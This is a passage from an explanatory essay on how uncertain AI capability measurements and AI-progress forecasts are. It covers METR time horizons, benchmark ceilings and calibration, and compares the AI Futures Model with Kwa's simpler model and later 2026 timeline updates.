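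METR compared the versions with a held-out test. For each system and each task family, it fitted the curve without that system's results on the family and then predicted them. It left out whole families so that results on near-copies of a task couldn't inform the prediction for that task. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems predicted best, by both squared error and likelihood. METR had first tried pulling each system's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as it pulled harder. Separate slopes apparently capture more noise than real difference between systems. Nguyen and Fithian reached much the same result.

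METR's figures imply that with the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours, and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. A shared slope makes every system's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so a separate chart of 80% horizons would show the same trend. But several other versions predicted nearly as well, and a test on existing tasks can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than any in the suite.

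### Public tasks and uncertain task lengths

About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most systems' 50% horizons by at most 5–10%, but lowers Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6's skill at optimisation problems explains this better than leaked answers do. All five RE-Bench research problems are public, and they are among the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of them, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had managed at most 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The system is also unusually good at other optimisation problems. METR concludes that a few tasks can move an estimate a long way, which is a problem whether or not anyone cheated.

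The human times add further noise, but METR's intervals treat them as exact. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Averaging several attempts reduces the error. Where METR has no human time, it uses expert estimates, for which the factor is about four.

Errors in the listed task lengths can bias the estimated horizons instead of canceling out. Suppose a suite has many two-hour tasks and only a few eight-hour ones. If someone lists a few of the two-hour tasks as eight-hour tasks by mistake, the mislabeled tasks make up a large share of the long tasks, and a system that can do only two-hour tasks will seem to complete some eight-hour ones. This makes a strong system's 50% horizon too long. When long tasks are listed as short, a system's failures on them look like failures on easy tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon.

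METR tried two corrections. The simpler one treats every task listed as longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, and it lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, but one can add more and see what happens. METR did this 200 times at each of several noise levels and fitted the relationship

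horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(cλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, with λ = 1 equal to the amount METR thinks is already there, and *c* is estimated from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the noise lengthened the horizon by a little over half on average, and extrapolating backwards shortens it by 36%. These are the corrected 50% horizons for four of the methods:

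| Method | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Success rate limited to 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| One slope for all systems | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival statistics | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The methods agree much better after the correction. The shared slope changes by only 6%, so part of its advantage may be that noise in the task lengths affects it less.

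The correction is very uncertain. In the simulations, adding an equal amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%, and METR can't rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60%. Even so, reasonable choices together lower the estimate from 12 hours to between 5 and 8. That range is still roughly within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, but at the very bottom of it, so the true horizon seems more likely to be below 12 hours than above.

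### Growth curves that the data cannot separate

Forecasters face uncertainty about the shape of the trend as well as about single systems. An independent Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data fitted four shapes to systems released up to December 2025. In one, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line, which means exponential growth. In two, the logarithm curves upwards, and in the fourth it gradually levels off.

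All four curves fit the data equally well. Each had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result) of 0.067, and estimates of how well they would predict left-out results didn't distinguish them either. But their forecasts differed greatly. The levelling-off curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the others always did eventually.

METR's data go back to 2019, and a commenter expected the older systems to rule out some of the proposed shapes for the trend, but adding them made little difference to the comparison. With them included, the trend had a visible bend that none of the smooth curves matched well, and the reanalysis did not include a straight line with a break in it. Later results have not settled which shape is right, because METR's suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

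The reanalysis also shows how much an 80% horizon depends on its definition. It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. An 80% success rate on one-hour tasks could therefore refer to a one-hour task of average difficulty or to one picked at random.

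Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, so it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks of average difficulty. Suppose also that a third of all one-hour tasks are average, a third are 4.7 times as hard and a third are 4.7 times as easy. The system succeeds on 80% of the average tasks, 46% of the harder ones and 95% of the easier ones. Its chance of success on a random one-hour task is therefore 74%, and tasks would have to be shorter than an hour for that chance to reach 80%.

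In the reanalysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for average tasks and less than one minute for random ones, compared with about 15 minutes in METR's original paper. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also used the random-task definition in another Bayesian model, but his 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. He suspects that the reanalysis treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If he is right, better data on task lengths would bring the two analyses' estimates closer together. Until then, a Bayesian interval for an 80% horizon mostly shows how certain the estimate is if the model is correct.

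### Why scores near 100% say little

A percentage point corresponds to a larger difference in capability near the ceiling than in the middle of the curve, so an error of the same size changes the estimate more near the ceiling. The table shows how far one extra point moves the estimated capability on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and how long the frontier takes to advance that far at 0.55 units a year.

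| Change in score | Change in capability | Time at the frontier's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.04 | 1 month |
| 80% to 81% | 0.06 | 1.4 months |
| 90% to 91% | 0.12 | 2.5 months |
| 95% to 96% | 0.23 | 5 months |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 | 15 months |

On a 100-question test, one lucky answer at the top of the scale can look like more than a year of progress.

The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* reports how uncertainty in the ECI varies with a model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The second estimate is about five times as uncertain, which is what the logistic curve gives if scores scatter equally at both levels.

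Epoch AI assumes that benchmark scores scatter less as they approach 100%, which makes a capability estimate based on a score of 95% only about 2.3 times as uncertain as one based on a score of 50%. The assumption is reasonable for scatter caused by chance, because a system that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. It is less reasonable for scatter caused by mistakes in the answer key, which don't become rarer as systems improve.

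Scores are usually least certain for the best systems, since few benchmarks are hard enough for them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's internal version of the index, reports that most of the benchmarks were below Claude Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's score less certain. Anthropic had hundreds of benchmarks, and adding more easy ones would have done very little to reduce the uncertainty.

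### Checking whether intervals are the right width

Intervals are calibrated if they contain the true value at their stated rate. Researchers can check this for predicted scores but not for capability, which is never observed. If a statistical model gives 80% intervals for 1,000 scores, about 800 of the scores should fall inside their intervals.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab checked the calibration of its four-axis index by calculating, for each score, how much of the model's predicted distribution was below it. A score at the median of the distribution gets 0.5, and one near the top gets a value close to 1. If the model is well calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 0 or 1, the prediction intervals are too narrow. The index had too many near 0.5, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

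The same index also understated uncertainty in another way. Of ten runs of the computation, six settled on one solution and four on another. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, but they placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI systems differently.

The forecasts differed between the six runs and the other four. On abstract puzzles, the six runs estimate that the best systems have probably passed the average person and will overtake top performers by mid-2028, while the other four estimate that they are still below the average person. On long practical tasks, the six runs predict that AI will pass committees of specialists by mid-2027. The other four place the human groups much lower and predict that AI will pass all of them soon.

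The main forecasts and their intervals come from the six runs alone. A run tends to stay near the first good solution it finds, so the number of runs that end up at each solution depends partly on where they start, and the 60% share doesn't mean these forecasts are 60% likely to be right. The builders reported both sets of dates, which is more useful than a single average that neither solution supports. For the ECI, Epoch AI accepts a fit only if its separate chains of draws agree closely.

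So intervals can be too wide for scores and still be too narrow for dates. The scores constrain how AI systems compare with each other on the benchmarks they took, but they don't settle where people fall on some of the axes, and the dates depend on those positions.

### How errors grow in later calculations

Researchers often use capability estimates as data for something else, and small errors can become large ones. An example is Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. In their formula *k*, the effect of compute on capability, divides a number in an exponent, so a moderate change in it has a large effect:

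| Systems used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The sixfold estimate uses the average *k*. The published range of 1 to 50 runs from the bottom of the lowest interval to the top of the highest, so it isn't a 95% interval for the average. The intervals account for scatter in the yearly gain from algorithms but not for error in *k*, even though each *k* comes from only four systems.

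The estimate also depends on the method. Estimating *k* from all systems with known training compute gives a 2.7-fold fall per year, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.5. Fitting compute and release date together gives a 20-fold fall, with an interval of 7 to 40. These intervals don't overlap, although they come from largely the same data. The first method attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to compute, because later systems had more of both. The second has trouble separating the two effects for the same reason. Either interval alone would make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

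Ho and colleagues also tested whether they could use their scale to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They simulated AI systems with known capabilities, doubled the pace of progress at a chosen date, and generated noisy scores on 30 benchmarks, with each system tested on a quarter of them. They then estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted a line with one bend to the best systems. They counted an acceleration if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it.

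With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two or three months. But when Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the period. If progress accelerated in one out of ten periods and the method caught nine out of ten accelerations, 100 periods would produce nine true alarms and 34 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real. They recommend using the method to decide what to investigate, not as proof.

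On real data, the method estimated that the pace rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. This was just below the paper's threshold of 2, so it did not count as an acceleration.

Anthropic runs a similar test on its internal index. According to the online notes, it splits the trend at an earlier system and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up. By itself, a ratio slightly above 1 is very weak evidence, because noise would push the ratio above 1 about half the time even if the true pace never changed. An interval around the ratio and a false-alarm rate from simulated data would make the result more informative, especially if Anthropic chose the splitting point after seeing the scores.

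### What a complete report would state

A complete report would give the estimate, the interval and its probability level, and say which errors the interval covers. It would then give the results of other reasonable analyses, because resampling can't reveal a bad choice of curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, this might read:

On METR's 228 tasks, mostly in software, the 50% time horizon is 12 hours. The 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours accounts for the choice of tasks and chance variation in the AI's attempts. Using the same slope for all systems lowers the estimate to about 8 hours, and using only the private tasks lowers it to 7. Correcting for uncertain task lengths would probably lower the estimate by a quarter or more. No task takes longer than 30 hours. The result also does not measure performance in everyday work.

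Most readers would need only those few sentences. Researchers who want to use the estimate in their own calculations need more, including the results on individual tasks and the full set of Bayesian draws or bootstrap results. They could calculate how likely one system is to be better than another, or how uncertain a growth rate is, from draws that cover all systems together, but not from a separate interval for each system.

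The report should also state how often earlier intervals contained the actual results. If a developer published 90% intervals for 50 scores before running the tests, about 45 of the results should fall inside them. If only 30 did, readers would have good reason to treat the developer's next interval as too narrow, however carefully the developer calculated it.

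## Simple links against detailed simulators

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AI will take over AI research against outcomes, as developers can with the intervals they publish for benchmark scores once the results are in. Readers have to judge these forecasts by their assumptions and by how earlier versions turned out. The best-documented example is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released in December 2025. Two months later, Thomas Kwa of METR published a much simpler replacement, and he and the group disagree about how much the simplification helps.

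### How the AI Futures Model works

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary too. Superintelligence comes after that, and means AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work.

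The original version uses METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The modeller guesses the time horizon an AI would need to automate all coding, then extrapolates the past relationship between horizons and effective compute to estimate the effective compute required. The simulator steps forward in time until effective compute reaches that amount. At each step, researchers and computing power produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute. Higher effective compute automates more coding, which speeds up the research.

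Once AI does all the coding, the company runs short of computing power for experiments, and faster coding helps less and less. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. With the settings of Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, the second effect usually outweighs the first. If only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would typically take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, though, each doubling takes less time than the last.

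### The parameter that moves the date by 21 years

One of the model's 33 parameters is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", *d*. Each doubling of the time horizon takes *d* times as much growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, as the doubling before. If effective compute grows at a steady rate and the first doubling takes a time *T*, then *n* doublings take

T (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

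or simply *nT* if *d* is 1. Kwa cites a requirement of about 125 years of human work from the model. Getting there from four hours takes 16 doublings, at 2,000 working hours a year. If the first doubling takes five months, the results are:

| *d* | Time for 16 doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 months | never |
| 0.95 | 56 months | 100 months |
| 0.9 | 41 months | 50 months |
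| 0.8 | 24 months | 25 months |

The differences are larger in the full model. Kwa's note for METR reports that changing this one parameter can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In the model, growth in computing power and staff slows over time, so any extra effective compute the Automated Coder requires would have to come from years of slower growth.

The data don't determine *d*, since straight and upward-curving trends fit METR's results equally well. The argument for a value below 1 is theoretical. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually shoot upwards. But that doesn't show when the curve starts to bend, or how sharply.

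The required horizon is also a guess. Until April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's authors, set it at three years with 80% reliability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that he then cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant five months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about eight months.

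### titotal's critique

The same kind of curve had already caused problems in an earlier model. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research during 2027, with a statistical model to support the dates. A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model's code and published a long critique.

The model gave roughly 40% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The 80% horizon started at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. All the doublings together take 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in the autumn of 2028 whatever its starting value. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was ten years of work. The curve reaches it in 37 months from 15 minutes and in 41 months from 15 seconds. On an exponential curve, starting from 15 seconds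 would add 27 months instead of four. AI's ability in 2025 therefore had little effect on the forecast.

titotal also pointed out how extreme the curve becomes. It goes from a horizon of 1,000 work-years to one of 10,000 in about five weeks, too short a time for new chips, data or staff to make a difference. Faster research by AI couldn't explain the jump either, because another part of the model already counted it. One defender replied that an AI attempting a thousand-year task would get a correspondingly long time to do it, so such horizons are less absurd than they sound. That answers the complaint about very long horizons, but it doesn't explain what would improve the AI so much in five weeks.

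Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged several of the errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they did not accept that the errors overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland agreed that so many free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast, but still thought it important to make a best guess at every relevant factor. Another reader thought that if a curve is very sensitive to numbers its builders choose by feel, they might as well draw it by hand.

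The critique is persuasive, but the curve it centres on has only three numbers. A short formula can mislead as much as a long program if the data don't determine its shape.

The AI Futures Model replaced this model eight months later. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. New parameter estimates added about one of those five years, and slower expected growth in computing power and staff added another. The remaining three came from changes to the model itself. In the new version, research requires computing power for experiments, and early AI help speeds up research much less, partly because the new version corrects a mistake in how diminishing returns were treated. The old model's intervals did not show how far such revisions could move the date.

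### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa dropped time horizons altogether. He links effective compute directly to *f*, the share of AI research that AI can do:

f = σ( v (log CS − log E) )

*C* is computing power and *S* is the efficiency of the algorithms, so *CS* is effective compute. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work, and *v* sets how quickly that share rises. Near the top of the curve, the share left for people falls as a power of effective compute but never reaches zero.

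The link is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose AI could do 40% of the research in January 2026. The logit of 40% is about −0.4 and that of 99% is about 4.6, so automation has to rise by 5.0 units. The note has algorithms improving 5 times a year and computing power growing 2.6 times, so effective compute grows 13 times a year. The time needed is

5.0 × (1/v) / ln 13

| 1/*v* | Growth in effective compute needed | Years to 99% | Date |
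|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,800 times | 2.9 | late 2028 |
| 3 | 3.3 million times | 5.8 | late 2031 |
| 4.2 | 1.3 billion times | 8.2 | early 2034 |

Kwa allows 1/*v* to be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.2, and guessing a different value in that range can move the date by more than five years. The starting share matters less. With 1/*v* at 3, starting from 25% instead of 50% adds about 1.3 years.

This calculation holds growth constant, which the full model does not. Its second equation gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

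S′/S = ( L / (1 − f) )^α C^ζ / S^β

*L* is the number of human researchers. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain. Going from 40% to 90% automation multiplies the labour on each remaining task by six. But extra labour has diminishing returns, and with α at 0.2, in the middle of Kwa's range, research speeds up only 1.4 times. Dividing by S^β makes each improvement harder than the last. With β at 0.65, doubling efficiency cuts its growth rate by more than a third if nothing else changes.

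The model also assumes that the number of human staff will double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year, and that computing power will grow more slowly after 2029. With all the parameters near the middle of their ranges, a rough run of the equations reaches 99% in late 2032, while the constant-growth calculation with the same values reaches it in late 2031. On these assumptions, the feedback from automation makes up for only part of the slowdown in staff and computing growth.

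Kwa's small simulation therefore keeps the larger model's feedback loop. He guessed the parameters from other models and from asking around, instead of fitting them to outcomes, and the project took him about 15 hours. He removed most of the larger model's separate claims. His simulation does not model research taste separately, has no point at which AI does everything, and does not let one task partly substitute for another.

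Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's main results are fairly robust to simplification, because his median date, 2032, also implies very powerful AI in the early 2030s. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because he started from that model and kept several of its assumptions about inputs.

### Whether fewer parameters mean less uncertainty

One AI Futures Model author welcomed Kwa's attempt but thought its forecast that AI would do 99% of AI research before 2040 was implausibly confident. The author also doubted that uplift measurements would give narrower ranges than time horizons, because there was so little evidence about uplift. After talking, the two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

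Another reader objected to treating the wide range from 2028 to 2049 as a fault, arguing that if the future is that uncertain, a model with a narrower range is overconfident. Kwa answered that much of the range comes from guessing how horizons relate to automation, and that researchers could avoid that guess by measuring uplift. He also said his overall view was less certain than his model's output.

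He argued that even rough figures for uplift make the latest dates unlikely. If uplift was 1.6 times at the start of 2026, AI could do 37.5% of the work. If that share was at most 20% a year earlier, it was rising by at least 0.88 logit units a year. At that rate, it would reach 99% in less than six years.

However, the argument depends heavily on two guesses. The first is the figure of 1.6, which came from the AI Futures Project's website. The author replied that it should have been 1.8, which raises the share to 44% and shortens the wait from 5.8 years to 4.1. The second is the share at the start of 2025. If it was 10% instead of 20%, the original figure of 1.6 gives a wait of only three years. A simple link makes it easy to see how much each guess matters.

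Later in 2026 Kwa tried to replace one of them with data. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa treated research output as the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of a researcher's time before AI. If coding took half the time and AI helped with nothing else, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. He found that this factor barely changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the formula assumes.

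The estimate changes much more with the share of time spent coding, which Kwa fixed at half despite being unsure of it. A share of 30% gives 1.9 times, and 70% gives 4.3. The amount of useful code is also uncertain. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and an adjustment of that size lowers the estimate to about 2.1. Some of the remaining code may be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on a central estimate of 2.5, but colleagues at METR disagreed with drawing so much from a single number.

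Meanwhile the AI Futures Project moved some way towards his position. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and added two alternatives, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift. They also published a three-parameter model in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo set current uplift at 2, uplift for an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

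They considered evidence for a present uplift as low as 1.04, from a METR study, and as high as 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff. With the other settings unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. This range is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, but it leaves out uncertainty about the doubling time and whether the trend is exponential.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence, but he had chosen the parameters for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that a wish to confirm existing views may have influenced its authors, though they tried not to look at the results first.

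### Why a wrong model can forecast better

A more detailed model can be closer to the truth and still give worse forecasts. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of two parts:

bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains even with unlimited data, because the model leaves something out. Variance is the error from fitting the model to a small and noisy sample. Adding detail to a model usually lowers bias and raises variance.

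Suppose a capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and this yearly gain is slowly increasing, so the trend follows a parabola rather than a straight line. A forecaster has five years of scores, each with random noise of 2 points, and wants to predict the trend two years after the last score.

| Yearly rise in the growth rate | Scores per year | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, parabola |
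|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 1 | 5.0 points | 7.9 points |
| 0.6 points | 4 | 4.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 1.6 points | 1 | 11.5 points | 7.9 points |

In the first row the straight line does better, because five noisy scores give such a poor estimate of the bend that ignoring it is better. With four times as much data, or a much stronger bend, the parabola does better. Statistical models of AI results show the same pattern. One slope shared by all systems predicted METR's hidden results better than a separate slope for each. An index with four axes did better than a one-dimensional version when the data included people.

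Research on forecasting in other fields mostly favours simple methods. Since 1982 the statistician Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of contests, the M-competitions, in which forecasters predict the next values of many real series, such as sales or economic statistics. In the early contests, complex statistical methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones. In 2015 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple and complex forecasting. None found, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy, and complexity raised the error by 27% on average in the 25 papers with usable figures.

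Complex methods have done better in more recent contests. A hybrid of a standard statistical method and a neural network won the fourth M-competition, which had 100,000 series. Machine-learning methods won the fifth, which used Walmart sales data, although fewer than one team in ten beat the best simple benchmark. Extra detail should help in these contests because they supplied thousands of related series to learn from. But a forecaster of automated AI research has one series, and only its first couple of years show much automation.

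That seems a good reason to prefer Kwa's approach, but the methods in the contests mostly extended past patterns over short periods. They did not have to predict a process that might begin to speed itself up.

### What simple trends leave out

The main reason for building a simulator is to model feedback, the effect of AI on the pace of AI research. A trend fitted to years in which people did nearly all the research can't include the effect of AI doing most of it. AI Futures also expects limits on chips, investment and energy to slow the growth of some inputs, which would bend the trend down, while feedback would bend it up. A straight line is right only if these effects cancel out.

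Bottlenecks matter for similar reasons. Under a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of AI progress scales with the speed of research labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, research labour has to become 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Someone who extended a trend in labour uplift and treated the result as the speed-up in overall progress would greatly overestimate that speed-up.

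Simple trends also miss changes in the rate of progress. For example, the slow trend from before reasoning models would have predicted only half of the following year's rise in the ECI. A detailed simulator would probably have missed the rest too, unless its builders had anticipated reasoning models and included them.

Modelling each part of a forecast separately makes errors easier to locate. An older group of simulators, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, estimated how much companies would spend, how much computing power the money would buy and how fast algorithms would improve. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the first two estimates were close, but that algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one, enough to spoil the forecast even with the other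 parts right. Because the simulators estimated algorithmic progress separately, later modellers knew to replace that part.

### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* made many predictions with dates, so people can check it. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, found progress about one month behind the scenario and noted that the predictions due by then were the easiest to verify. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged their own scenario more strictly in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August, with more data, they had raised the estimate to 70–90%.

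The result depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66% in February, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. According to one critic, uplift, the quantity most important to the scenario, was at only 17% of its predicted level. The authors later explained that they had lowered their estimate of the starting uplift.

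The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so a score below 100% is not a failure. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends treating the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile fast case. It also wasn't produced by running the statistical model, so the grading doesn't show whether the model's details improved the forecast. Testing that would require grading a simple extrapolation from April 2025 on the same predictions.

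Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's August median was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070. Both used the same simulator, so the gap of more than two years between their August medians must come mostly from their parameter settings and the adjustments they made by hand afterwards.

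### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main finding, that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. If 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, AI alone would speed up progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

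Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's from August, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The acceleration would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, after a year behind it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland's previous median was around 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

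The simple uplift model would have done no better. With Kokotajlo's settings, coding uplift would have reached about 2.5 by November. If coding is half of research, researchers would then be about 1.6 times as fast, and by Greenblatt's rule progress would be only 1.3 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by a true total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the size of either model's error is uncertain.

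The cause is in dispute too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that still gets new posts, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's systems began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's systems did not start improving faster until late 2025. Each company's progress accelerated once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the result of the same change in training methods, made later. If so, AI contributed much less to it, and the August forecast may not have been wrong.

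Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Evidence from OpenAI also points the other way. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the company's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

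The November update also contains what is probably the closest thing to a direct comparison of simple and detailed models. The authors kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and set their results beside several simple extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
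| Trend in the share of research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential trend in labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The simulator gives the earliest date, partly because it includes further acceleration from automation. That date is also the least secure result in the table, since it comes from the few runs that had seemed least likely in August. Requiring the runs to also show an acceleration of 1.2 in May moved the date later. None of the dates in the table has arrived, so it shows how much the methods disagree but can't yet show which is better.

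### What a fair test would look like

Past data can hardly be used to test Kwa's model, but both models could be tested against future data. Their builders would publish the code and parameters on the same day, with the same data on computing power, benchmark scores and uplift, and would change nothing afterwards.

The targets would have to be things others can measure within a year or so, such as the ECI's frontier after six and twelve months, uplift in a randomised trial, and the 80% time horizon on a fixed task suite. The two models don't produce all of these directly, so each builder would also have to publish the formula for converting the model's output into the targets. The comparison should also include a straight-line forecast and a forecast of no change. If neither model beat the straight line, the choice between them would matter little for forecasts of that length.

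The judges would score whole probability distributions instead of medians. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If one model gave an event a 4% chance and another gave it 20%, the second would score ln 5, or about 1.6 points, higher if the event occurred and ln(0.96/0.80), or about 0.18 points, lower if it didn't. The score rewards wide ranges when the outcome is uncertain and penalises them when it isn't, which is what Kwa and his critics disagreed about.

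A test like this would still mix the effect of the model with the effect of the person who set its parameters, so several forecasters should set the parameters for both models. The builders could also switch off parts of the simulator one at a time, for example by fixing *d* at 1 or removing research taste, to see which details improve its forecasts.

Quarterly results from a few companies are closely related, so a dozen might provide only two or three independent tests of the forecasts, and an early lead for either model could easily be luck. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down, the judges would need a rule, set in advance, for deciding which forecasts still count.
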